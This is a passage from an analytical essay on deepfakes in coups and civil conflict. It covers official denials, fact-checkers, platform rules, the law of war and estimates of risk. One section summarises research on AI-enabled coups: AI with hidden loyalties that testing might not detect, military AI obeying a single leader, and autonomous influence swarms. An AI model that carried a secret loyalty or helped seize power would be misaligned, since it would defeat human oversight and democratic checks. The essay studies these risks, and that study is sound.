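Pre-bunking needs no special equipment and reaches people who never check a file's history, but the government must guess the lie correctly. Ukraine did so in 2022 when it warned of a fake surrender. Because that lie concerned Zelensky's own conduct, he could promise not to surrender. A warning about fake rebellions is harder to make believable, because Zelensky could not promise that General Zaluzhny would never rebel, and the public would have to trust the government on the point in dispute.

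A president who fears that the army chief is about to defect could falsely warn that a foreign power is preparing a deepfake of the chief's defection. If the chief then really defects, many people will dismiss the video without any further denial from the government. Honest and dishonest warnings may have the same wording, so outsiders can judge them only by the evidence that comes with them.

Governments that warn of a planned fabrication often withhold their evidence to protect their sources. On 3 February 2022, American officials said that Russia was planning to stage a video of a Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as an excuse to invade, but they did not publish their evidence. Russia invaded three weeks later without releasing a video quite like the one described. The warning may have worked, the plan may have changed, or the intelligence may have been partly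 wrong.

*Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a 2024 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Russia's heavy use of AI fakes has made Ukrainians significantly more sceptical of everything they see online. The paper attributes this to the fakes, but frequent official warnings about them could have the same effect.

### Denial when the official cannot speak

A denial by the person impersonated is the best answer to most fakes, but it works only if the audience is willing to believe it. In May 2017 hackers planted false quotations from Qatar's emir on the website of the state news agency, the official channel where people would normally have checked them. Qatar said within hours that they were fake, but Saudi and Emirati media kept reporting them, and in June several Arab states cut ties with Qatar. Byman and colleagues cite the episode as a precedent for deepfakes that provide an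 excuse for conflict.

A detained leader has a harder problem, because a genuine message can confirm that he has lost. After officers deposed President Ali Bongo in August 2023, a video from his residence showed him asking friends abroad to "make noise". The video proved that he was alive, but it also showed any officer still hesitating that he was a prisoner appealing to foreigners for help.

In *US military must prepare for POW concerns in the deepfake era*, Kallberg and Hamilton suggest that every soldier record a verified video before deployment, to help analysts recognise later fakes if the soldier is captured, and that the army warn soldiers and the public about such fakes in advance. The same measures could work for ministers and generals, but only against fabrications. Comparing a forced confession with the earlier recording would only confirm who was speaking, as it probably would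 have in Myanmar.

*"Deepfakes" and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2020), by the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the student Summer Crocket, proposes using phone location data to show that an official was somewhere else when a video was supposedly made. This would be dangerous during a coup. In July 2016, Turkish commandos raided President Erdoğan's hotel shortly after he had left, and a public record of his movements would have helped them find him.

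| Method | Official is detained | Official is ill | Official is free but cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live denial | Captors can prevent or script it | Possible, but may reveal the illness | Needs a phone line or a studio |
| Warning in advance | Still works | Still works, but may add to doubts about a genuine address | Still works |
| Content credentials | Captors may hold the keys | Show where a recording came from, not whether the speaker can govern | Equipment may sign offline, but someone must deliver the file |
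| Agreed official channel | Fails if the captors seize it | A deputy can use it | Fails if it is the channel that has gone down |
| Deputy who speaks in person | Works if the deputy is free | Works if people accept the deputy's authority | Works |

The last row is the easiest for governments to improve. In Turkey, General Dündar could speak for the army while its chief was a prisoner. A government could publish in peacetime who speaks for the armed forces if the chief cannot, and through which stations or accounts. Plotters would then know whom to arrest first, so the list should be long enough that they are likely to miss somebody.

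### Official fact-checkers

Some governments employ people to expose false claims about the state. India's Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, has run a fact-checking unit since 2019. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, founded in 2021, belongs to the National Security and Defense Council, which the president chairs. These bodies can ask a brigade whether a soldier exists, or ask a general's staff whether he gave a speech, and get an answer in minutes, while an independent journalist may wait days.

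Their rebuttals vary greatly in quality. The Indian unit published the football clip behind the fake General Subramani, but the army's own fact-checking account published nothing that a reader could check when it denied, in October 2026, the rumour that Modi would remove General Seth. The posts had also claimed that Seth had criticised the chief election commissioner and that officers had orders to disobey him. IANS quotes the account's reply, which called the claims fabricated and named two accounts on X. The army can speak with authority about what its officers have been told, but it has no special knowledge of what the prime minister plans.

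The serious objection is that a government may label its critics' genuine videos as fake. Those October rumours came amid protests over electoral rolls, a dispute to which the government was a party. The president's council was also a party to the dispute when Ukraine's center ruled on videos of a general the president would soon replace. Critics of the center can also point to a list it published in July 2022 of foreigners it accused of promoting Russian narratives. The list included the American political scientist John Mearsheimer, who had argued that NATO's expansion provoked the war. His argument is an opinion that may be wrong, but he did not fabricate anything by making it.

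A 2023 Indian rule would have pressured platforms to remove anything about the government's business that an official unit called fake, false or misleading, because they could otherwise lose their legal protection for what users post. The Bombay High Court struck the rule down in September 2024, but the unit can still publish its opinions. This seems right, because a false verdict from an official fact-checker does less harm if the video stays up for others to examine.

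StopFake provided an independent check in Ukraine in November 2023 by finding the original footage used to make the fake video of Zaluzhny. An official unit can earn trust by publishing the original recording and by admitting when a damaging statement is genuine, as the Philippine army did with Colonel Mongao's.

### Platforms, labels and shutdowns

Facebook's owner, Meta, removed the fake Zelensky video in 2022 under a rule against manipulated video. In 2024, after its independent Oversight Board criticised the rule, Meta stopped removing videos solely because AI had altered them and began labelling them instead, which helps explain why it refused France's request to remove the fake coup video. TikTok requires users to label realistic AI-made scenes and applies some labels automatically by reading content credentials.

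Several governments now require labels on AI material. China's rules took effect in September 2025, South Korea's in January 2026 and India's in February 2026, and the EU's AI Act set August 2026 as the start date for its own. Labels work against people like the teenager in Burkina Faso, who wanted views and might have accepted a caption, but they do little against a plotter who already risks life in prison and can use software that adds no mark. If viewers get used to seeing labels, they may find an unlabelled fake more credible.

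Rules on deepfakes also leave governments some freedom to use them. The EU's act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. The Jamestown Foundation's *Deepfakes with Chinese Characteristics* notes that China tightly restricts the spread of deepfakes, but that the restrictions don't appear to apply to state-linked operations.

India's 2026 rules also cut the time platforms have to obey a government or court removal order from 36 hours to three. That is quick enough to stop some fakes before they spread widely. But investigators struggled for far longer than three hours to identify the men in uniform who criticised the government that July, and under such a short deadline platforms would have to remove a real soldier's complaint before anyone knew whether it was real.

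An internet shutdown is a crude defence against fabricated statements because it also blocks the rebuttals. In Turkey in 2016, users lost access to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for part of the night of the coup attempt. If the authorities or the plotters had also cut mobile data, Erdoğan could not have made his video call. Gabon's government cut the internet as voting ended in August 2023, and service returned only after officers had announced their coup on television. A shutdown also makes whoever controls the television studio the main source of news, which helps a government only while it controls the studio.

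### Governments that make deepfakes

Democracies may also want to use these techniques against other countries. US Special Operations Command has publicly sought the technology for influence operations. In a 2023 Brookings Institution paper, Byman and colleagues proposed a "Deepfakes Equities Process", modelled on the one American agencies use when they find a flaw in widely used software. The agencies decide whether to tell the manufacturer, which protects everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it against an adversary. Several agencies debate the choice so that the one that wants to use the flaw does not decide alone. Byman and colleagues also suggested an international code of conduct.

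Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian, in *Government Use of Deepfakes*, a 2024 report for CSIS, put five invented scenarios to six people with experience in defence, technology or government. They recommend that officials consider seven factors:

- whether the deepfake is likely to work
- how large its audience would be
- whom it might harm
- whether it is legal
- whom it depicts
- what it is for
- how easily others could trace it to the government that made it

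Their general advice is not to use deepfakes, because discovery would damage a democratic government's credibility, though they allow for rare exceptions.

One of their examples is close to a fabricated allegiance statement. An intelligence agency makes a fake video in which two senior Russian security officials discuss something that sounds treasonous, and arranges for only Vladimir Putin to see it. In Lostri, Byman and colleagues (2024), *How Should Governments Use Deepfakes?*, a podcast discussion of the report, Byman points out that Putin would also want to keep the video quiet. But the agency would need to plant it somewhere credible, and successful operations often leak when somebody wants credit for them. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024), in *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?*, add that the adversary might purge its officers or speed up an invasion. They want a review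 group run from the White House to include someone from civil society with a security clearance, to consider the effects at home.

The case against such operations is stronger than the general worry about credibility suggests, because much of the harm would fall on genuine defectors. Once an agency had faked one general's disloyalty, a dictator could claim that it had faked the next general's too.

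John Tramazzo, a US Army lawyer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, would limit deepfakes to deception in armed conflict. He also imagines a leader who agrees in advance to let the government imitate him after his death. If Zelensky were killed, for instance, a deepfake of him could still appear on the news to congratulate his soldiers. Such a deepfake would deceive the country's own army about who was commanding it, and everyone interviewed for the CSIS report opposed using deepfakes on a government's own population. Once a government had admitted to such a plan, no recording could prove that its leader was alive.

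### Fake orders to an enemy's troops

The law of war permits a good deal of lying. The International Committee of the Red Cross lists spreading false information as a lawful ruse, alongside camouflage and decoys. Völkerrechtsblog's *The new era of disinformation wars* concludes that a deepfake of an enemy commander ordering his own troops to retreat from important cities is probably a permitted ruse. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding study by legal experts, gives bogus orders in an enemy commander's name as an example of a lawful ruse. Military Wiki also lists inducing enemy soldiers to rebel as lawful, in much the same words as an older US Army manual. By these standards, a Russian deepfake of Zaluzhny calling for mutiny was probably lawful as a method of war.

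The law of war forbids perfidy. *Scenario 15*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, gives four conditions for it. The deception must concern a protection under that law, invite the enemy to trust in that protection, be intended to betray that trust, and lead to death, injury or capture. The United States does not accept that capture alone is enough. Jensen and Crocket describe a fake video in which a chief of defence tells his units that the enemy has agreed to surrender and that they should stand down. The enemy then walks up to their lines and opens fire. This is perfidy because the defenders held back out of respect for the rule that protects people who surrender.

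A faked ceasefire is close to the boundary between a lawful ruse and perfidy. Nextgov's *Pentagon labels computer morphing a war crime* (1999) reported that Defense Department lawyers considered it a war crime to broadcast a false image of an enemy leader announcing a ceasefire. O'Brien (2001), a US Navy lawyer, replied in *Information Operations and the Law of Perfidy* that the rule against perfidy allows more deception than many planners had assumed. He imagined an American aircraft breaking into Yugoslav television during the 1999 bombing with a fake Slobodan Milošević, who looks exhausted and promises "appropriate instructions" to his commanders, which leads to mass desertions. The fake Milošević never says that a ceasefire is in force, so Yugoslav soldiers have no legal reason to hold their fire, and the broadcast looks more like a ruse.

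Two other rules could still prohibit a deepfake of a general. Treaty law forbids using the enemy's uniforms and insignia to help one's own operations, and a fake general usually wears a uniform. CCDCOE explains that lawyers disagree about whether this rule covers digital symbols or only physical objects, and the same doubt would apply to a deepfaked uniform. Attackers must also take constant care to spare civilians. Jensen and Crocket's fake surrender could break this rule because it draws people out of their shelters to celebrate just before the shooting starts.

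### Provoking a coup in peacetime

These rules apply only during an armed conflict. If a state at peace with its neighbour sends a forged order to the neighbour's tank regiment, the permission to use ruses does not cover it. A one-night coup attempt seldom counts as an armed conflict either, so its plotters would face ordinary criminal law.

In peacetime, the forgery may violate the neighbour's sovereignty or amount to unlawful intervention in its affairs. The CSIS report explains that a state can violate another's sovereignty by usurping a function that belongs only to a government, and commanding the army is plainly one. Some states, however, regard sovereignty as a principle, not a rule that can be broken on its own. Unlawful intervention requires coercion, which has no agreed definition. Under one test in the report, interference is coercive if it deprives a state of control over the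 matter in question, as a forged order that moved a regiment would.

A fabricated allegiance statement is harder to classify because the officers who believe it make their own decision. Under the report's analysis, deepfakes meant to discredit a leader after a stolen election might be lawful, since propaganda usually is and coercion seems unlikely. That reasoning should not extend to a video that urges troops to seize the capital. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that no state may incite subversive activities aimed at the violent overthrow of another state's regime. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had intervened unlawfully by supporting the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, so a campaign like the Guatemalan one, which had its own invading force, would in principle be clearly unlawful.

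In practice the law works too slowly to help the government under attack. Guatemala appealed to the UN Security Council in June 1954, and on 20 June the Council called for an end to any action likely to cause bloodshed. The rebels ignored it. When Guatemala complained again, the United States argued that a regional body should handle the matter, and on 25 June the Council voted not to take up the complaint. Árbenz resigned two days later.

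## How much AI adds to the risk of a coup or civil conflict

People forged orders and falsely reported defections long before AI, so a fair estimate of the danger from AI should include only the risk it adds. AI could help plotters deceive the soldiers they need for a coup, or it could replace those soldiers. Nearly all the evidence concerns deception, and replacing soldiers is still hypothetical.

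### The argument for a serious added risk

Someone who thinks that AI fakes make coups and civil conflict much more likely has to defend most of these premises:

- Convincing fakes are cheap.
- Forgers can time them for the hours when officers are undecided.
- One forger can send many at once, each fitted to its recipient.
- Checks are weakest in those same hours.
- A short-lived error can have lasting effects.

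There is strong evidence that fakes are easy to make. GADMO (2026), a German-Austrian fact-checking network, published an analysis by the news agency AFP of dozens of hyperrealistic clips and images that had spread since November 2025. They showed supposed Ukrainian soldiers weeping or laying down their arms around the besieged city of Pokrovsk, and many drew millions of views. But the difficulty of making fakes may never have been the main obstacle. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021) found that malicious deepfakes played almost no part in that election, although politicians and researchers had widely predicted that they would disrupt it. Social networks had tightened their rules, California and Texas had passed laws, the public was warier, and good deepfakes were still hard to make. Forgers could also use selective editing and plain lies instead. Of these factors, only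 the technical difficulty has clearly gone since then, and Meneses warned against expecting the same outcome in other countries.

Forgers can time fakes to the news. The fake Zaluzhny spoke of his aide's death a day after it happened. According to *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat* (Zagrusvon, 2025), the cloned voice of President Marcos appeared in April 2024, amid high-level diplomacy and news of a joint exercise with American troops. Timing a fake to the first hours of a coup is much harder, because usually only the plotters know when they will move. Insiders are therefore best able to time a fake, but many of them have real channels and don't need one. The exception is a group like Turkey's 2016 plotters, who had troops but no top commander willing to speak for them.

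The idea of sending many officers different, tailored fakes is hypothetical, as nobody has documented a coup in which this happened. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which small AI models on ordinary computers wrote short political messages in the voices of different invented people, but notes that their use in real campaigns is untested. The mass-produced fakes on record are not tailored. For example, PolitiFact found that accounts posting fakes of weeping American soldiers often reused one background and one script.

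Sending more fakes also makes discovery more likely. If each recipient has a 10% chance of exposing a fake in time, a message to one officer goes unexposed 90% of the time, but the whole batch goes unexposed only 12% of the time when sent to twenty officers. Officers may also expose the fakes by comparing them, for example if two colonels find that messages from the same general promise them both the same job.

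Checks tend to fail when officers most need them, because plotters cut telephone lines and lock up the people who could answer. In 2024 Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, wrote that deepfakes had not yet caused tragic misunderstandings within armed forces, and credited mainly protected lines of communication and the chain of command. The company had a commercial reason to say the opposite, which makes its statement somewhat more credible. It also asked what would happen once communication broke down. A breakdown can hamper forgers too, because a fake has to reach the unit somehow, and if the forger's call gets through, the unit can probably ring headquarters. The forger gains a clear advantage only by controlling the lines or the person who answers.

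Corrections may also come too late. SOFREP's *Deepfake Season Is Here, and It's Targeting Power*, a commentary on elections, argues that a fake only has to circulate until someone corrects it. This is more plausible for a coup than for an election, since voters usually have days to hear a denial. Still, many errors can be undone, and Malet's soldiers were back in barracks by mid-morning. An error lasts when someone has died because of it, as at Otopeni airport, or when an officer has publicly joined the rebels and would face prison for switching back.

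### The sceptics' case and the replies

AI should matter most for fabricated statements of allegiance by named commanders, because there is rarely old footage to reuse of an army chief declaring for rebels. It should matter least for false announcements that the president has fled, which need only a confident announcer. AI also adds little where forged papers or miscaptioned footage will do. Forged papers moved troops in 1812, and in 2025 somebody used real footage of another president's arrest to spread a false report of a coup in Ivory Coast.

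Officers decide by talking to people they know. General Fromm stayed out of the 1944 plot because he telephoned a field marshal he trusted. Voice cloning exploits this habit. But asking questions and calling back still work as checks, so the danger is greatest for officers who rely on recognising the voice.

Quick denials offer limited reassurance because governments don't always issue them. Zelensky and the Kremlin answered their fakes the same day, but the Philippine president's office first denied the Marcos audio at 8:31 p.m. on 23 April 2024, which Zagrusvon estimates was three to four days after it went online. Zagrusvon inferred the upload time from surviving traces and outside statistics because YouTube no longer carries the original. News organisations spread the denial within hours, but Zagrusvon found no sign that YouTube had put a warning on the clip. The delay may overstate the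 danger, since an office has no reason to answer a clip that hardly anyone has seen. Even so, a delay of that length could matter in a coup, as the Soviet plotters of 1991 held power for only three days.

The sceptics' best evidence is that no deepfake is known to have changed a military unit's behaviour. Byman and colleagues, who warn about false orders, concede in the summary of their Brookings paper that such tactics "can and often will fail". Those who take the risk seriously reply that most past fakes were crude and the tools have improved. They can add that very few fakes have been released during a real struggle for power. Suppose a good fake released in those conditions would change a unit's behaviour one time in ten. There would still be a 59% chance of seeing no success after five attempts, though only a 4% chance after thirty. There have probably been fewer than five such attempts,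 so the lack of known successes is weak evidence that good fakes would fail.

But if so few tests have taken place, nobody has good evidence that the fakes would work either. Crudeness is also a less convincing explanation for the fakes' failure than it was in 2022. The Indian and Nigerian fakes of 2026 were made with newer tools and still moved nobody to act, although neither country had rivals claiming power.

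Finally, a plot seems to need real troops whatever the media report, which limits the risk to countries where somebody with soldiers is already prepared to use them. But a small number of soldiers can be enough. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups at the research institute Forethought, said in the podcast *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025) that a tenth of an army could succeed if it stormed the right buildings and the rest believed that everyone else had accepted the new leader. A faked statement from a general could help create that belief and keep the rest of the army in barracks.

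Civil conflict can start with even less planning than a coup. Where armed groups already distrust each other, one false report that the other side is about to attack could start the fighting. Romanian soldiers at Otopeni killed their own reinforcements after a night of televised alarms, with no AI involved. A clone of a commander's voice, sent to a militia's phones, could have the same effect, but that is an inference from an old case, and no AI example exists.

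### Which countries are most exposed

Recent coups are the most obvious warning sign. A country that has had one coup is more likely to have another, a pattern political scientists call the "coup trap", and its officers find reports of a new one easier to believe. In late August 2025, 64 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a successful coup in Africa or Latin America by the end of the year at 22% (*Will there be a successful coup in Africa or Latin America*, 2025). Soldiers took power in Guinea-Bissau three months later. A single outcome can't show that 22% was too low, but an officer in West Africa who hears that a barracks has mutinied has no reason to assume that the chance of a coup was only 1% before the report.

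Divided security forces make fakes harder to check, since rival forces have separate commanders and may not share codes. In Mali, the army, Tuareg-led movements, the jihadist group JNIM and foreign contractors all push their own versions of the war. Schroeder and Lutscher's team chose Mali as a case because its conflict, online networks and exposure to foreign influence could make AI manipulation especially harmful there. The team warns that Mali does not represent all of Africa.

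Corrections are hard to get across where few people trust the news. About 68% of Malian journalists and media workers in one survey worried about censorship or censored themselves, particularly on security matters. Bilal Tairou, an African fact-checker, says in New Lines Magazine's *Africa's AI Strongmen* that debunking videos of military leaders requires access to sources, and that many outlets in the region have closed or gone into exile. Official accounts can also be a poor place to check whether a video is real. According to Mohamed, those of Sudan's ruling Sovereign Council circulated an AI-generated video of the Jebel Marra region.

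Poor internet access limits how many people see an online fake directly, but it can also make the fake harder to expose. Schroeder and Lutscher's team reports that 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region were online in 2025, against 74% worldwide, and that radio was the most widely used source of news in 38 countries surveyed. Those who are online include journalists, civil servants and politicians, whose posts feed radio talk shows. By the time a story reaches a village by radio, listeners no longer have the clues that might have shown it was a fake, and they may never hear of an online correction.

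When a leader is missing, officers can't check with him, as happened in Gabon while President Bongo was in Morocco. Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute, describes a hypothetical in which a regime such as North Korea's uses AI to hide its leader's death and keep power. He also repeats the claim that belief in a deepfake triggered Gabon's coup attempt, but the mutineers' own statement doesn't support it.

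Sudan had nearly all of these weaknesses when war broke out in April 2023. Officers had seized power in 2021, the army and the RSF were rivals, independent media were weak, and Hemedti was soon out of public view. Yet there is no sign that AI helped to start the war, and Mohamed found that most of the false material during it was written lies or real footage taken out of context.

Most AI videos of soldiers in the region don't try to deceive anyone about who holds power. New Lines Magazine looked at TikTok accounts devoted to Burkina Faso's Ibrahim Traoré and to Sudan's two warring generals. The 25 most viewed videos had 95 million views in total. Many viewers knew that the speeches and songs were artificial and shared them anyway. One commented on an invented Traoré speech, "If this is AI, then let AI lead us." Such videos could make the next military takeover more popular with civilians,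 although nobody has measured that. Tairou thinks they make a small message look bigger than it is.

### Crowds of people who don't exist

AI can imitate a single general with authority, and it can also produce thousands of voices that have no authority. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and work towards shared goals while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to responses, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

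A swarm is persuasive because people treat separate witnesses as separate evidence. Take the commander from the earlier example, who thinks there is a 30% chance that the rebels are winning and will join them at two thirds. Suppose five apparent strangers each report that a nearby garrison has changed sides, and that each report is twice as likely if the rebels are winning as if they are losing. If the five are independent, the commander should raise the estimate to 93%. If one operator wrote all five, they count as a single report, and the estimate should rise only to 46%. A commander who mistakes the operator for five people could therefore join a losing rebellion.

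The later paper by Schroeder and Lutscher's team, which concentrates on Africa, sorts AI influence campaigns into four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. People direct many invented accounts, each with its own identity.
3. AI agents respond to reactions and adjust messages or targets with less supervision.
4. Agents also change the campaign's intermediate goals and share out the work themselves.

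As of October 2026, the team saw no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. It expects operations that combine people and AI to come first, with local people supplying the accounts, local phrasing and judgement. StopFake has found many bot-like accounts endorsing calls to lay down arms under AI videos of Ukrainian soldiers. These accounts create a false impression of mass support, but applauding a video is much simpler than what an autonomous swarm would do.

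In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and Cha's team blames the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. That may be right, but if most users never saw the messages because they followed other accounts, making messages easier to write won't necessarily help reach them.

Language also limits how much AI adds to the risk, because AI models perform worse in most African languages than in English. An AI-generated sergeant speaking Bambara may sound wrong to Malian soldiers. But software for detecting fakes also works less well in these languages, and a forger can hire a local speaker.

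Swarms of AI-run accounts seem poorly suited to swaying officers on the night of a coup. An officer choosing sides in an hour wants to know what a particular brigade commander thinks, and strangers online can't tell him. Swarms could do more in the months before a self-coup. Schroeder and Cha's team describes a scenario in which they spread doubt about courts and election commissions until the public accepts "emergency" measures, such as postponing a vote, with deepfakes of civic leaders endorsing them. A government could build on a network it already has. Ethiopia's government has what researchers call a "media army" of paid activists, influencers and supporters abroad, and pro-government accounts there have amplified AI-made images and voices promoting the country's claim to a Red Sea port.

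### Managing without the soldiers

The risk would change much more if plotters no longer had to win soldiers over. "AI-Enabled Coups", a 2025 Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines that possibility. Davidson accepts Singh's theory that a coup succeeds by making everyone expect it to succeed, but the theory assumes that a ruler depends on many people who can refuse orders. In Seoul, soldiers who stalled helped to save the National Assembly. Advanced AI could eventually do the work of soldiers and officials, and it would refuse orders only if somebody had designed it to.

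Davidson worries mainly about three ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could commission AI systems that obey him personally. A developer could give the systems a secret loyalty that testing might not detect. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to outmanoeuvre courts, parliaments and rivals. Davidson told Filan that under current American law it might be completely legal to program military robots to follow any instructions from the president.

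Plotters would win even if only 10% of the machines secretly served them, as long as the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Soldiers who stalled when in doubt protected South Korea's parliament because they were the ones under orders to attack it. Loyal machines that stalled in the same way would leave a parliament undefended.

| | Deceiving soldiers | Dispensing with them |
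|---|---|---|
| What plotters need | A believable message while people are unsure | Control of AI that does the work of soldiers and officials |
| What a doubtful soldier can do | Call back, stall or refuse | Very little, once machines do the job |
| Who could attempt it | Almost anyone, though insiders would do it best | A head of state, or the leaders of an AI company |
| Evidence | Many fakes, and no unit known to have moved | No case so far |
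| Main safeguard | Checking orders through a second channel | Limits on whom military AI obeys |

Deepfakes would hardly matter in an army of machines, because a drone verifies orders with a cryptographic key, not by its general's voice. Whoever held the key would command the drone, so a president attempting a self-coup would not need to deceive anyone.

The strongest objections to this scenario are technical, and Davidson raises some of them himself. An army would use hundreds of different AI systems to control different weapons, and someone would have to build a hidden loyalty into enough of them while military reviewers were looking for it. Davidson thinks this may prove impossible. As a safeguard, he suggests using AI from competing companies, so that one company's system drives a robot and another's can switch it off, but this would do little against a president who can give orders to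 both.

Hacking could also reduce the number of people a coup needs. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI models as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos let a smaller group disrupt important infrastructure at a well-chosen moment. Such a group could cut off the phones that officers use to check orders, which would make forged orders harder to catch, even those made without AI. But the group would still need people to obey it before it could govern.

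### What the forecasts cover

Experts have published several probabilities that people might quote in this debate, but none measures the risk from forged orders or fabricated allegiance statements.

| Forecast | Who made it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup in the United States | Davidson, August 2025 | About 10% |
| Two more of the eight largest democracies turn authoritarian by 2040, if AI progress is rapid | Median AI expert, mid-2026 | About 25% |
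| AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Median AI expert, mid-2026 | 62% |
| The same event by 2050 | Median superforecaster, mid-2026 | 70% |

Davidson calls his estimate "very made up". He reached it by assuming a 40% chance for each of two doubtful steps, which gives 16%, and then wondered whether it should be higher because either a company or a president might attempt a coup. He thinks an AI-enabled self-coup is considerably more likely in countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia.

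The other figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction). Without the assumption of rapid progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. A democracy can also become authoritarian through elections and new laws, without military involvement. Forecasters who expected a major harmful event mostly had in mind cyberattacks and failures of critical infrastructure.

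Records of actual cases are less alarming. In *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Targets Nigerian Military Leadership* (2026), the OECD's monitor classed the June 2026 video as a "hazard", meaning that it might plausibly lead to harm. The monitor did not class it as an "incident" because no harm had followed.

Without a forecast for fakes, a rough calculation can show what people disagree about. Suppose there are five coup attempts a year worldwide, one in five is close enough for a single message to decide, and a convincing fake appears in half of those. All three numbers are invented, though five a year is lower than Powell and Thyne's average of between seven and eight for 1950 to 2010. If such a fake changes the outcome one time in ten, AI changes the result of one coup attempt every twenty years on average. If it does so one time in two, the average is one every four years. People who worry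 about fakes and people who don't could agree on everything except how often a fake changes the outcome, which nobody has measured.

The calculation assumes that AI doesn't change the number of coup attempts. It might, because plotters act when they think they can succeed, and a colonel who overestimates deepfakes could go ahead with a plan he would otherwise have dropped. Some of the outcomes that AI changes would also favour governments. For example, a coup could fail because officers thought a real video of a general changing sides was fake.
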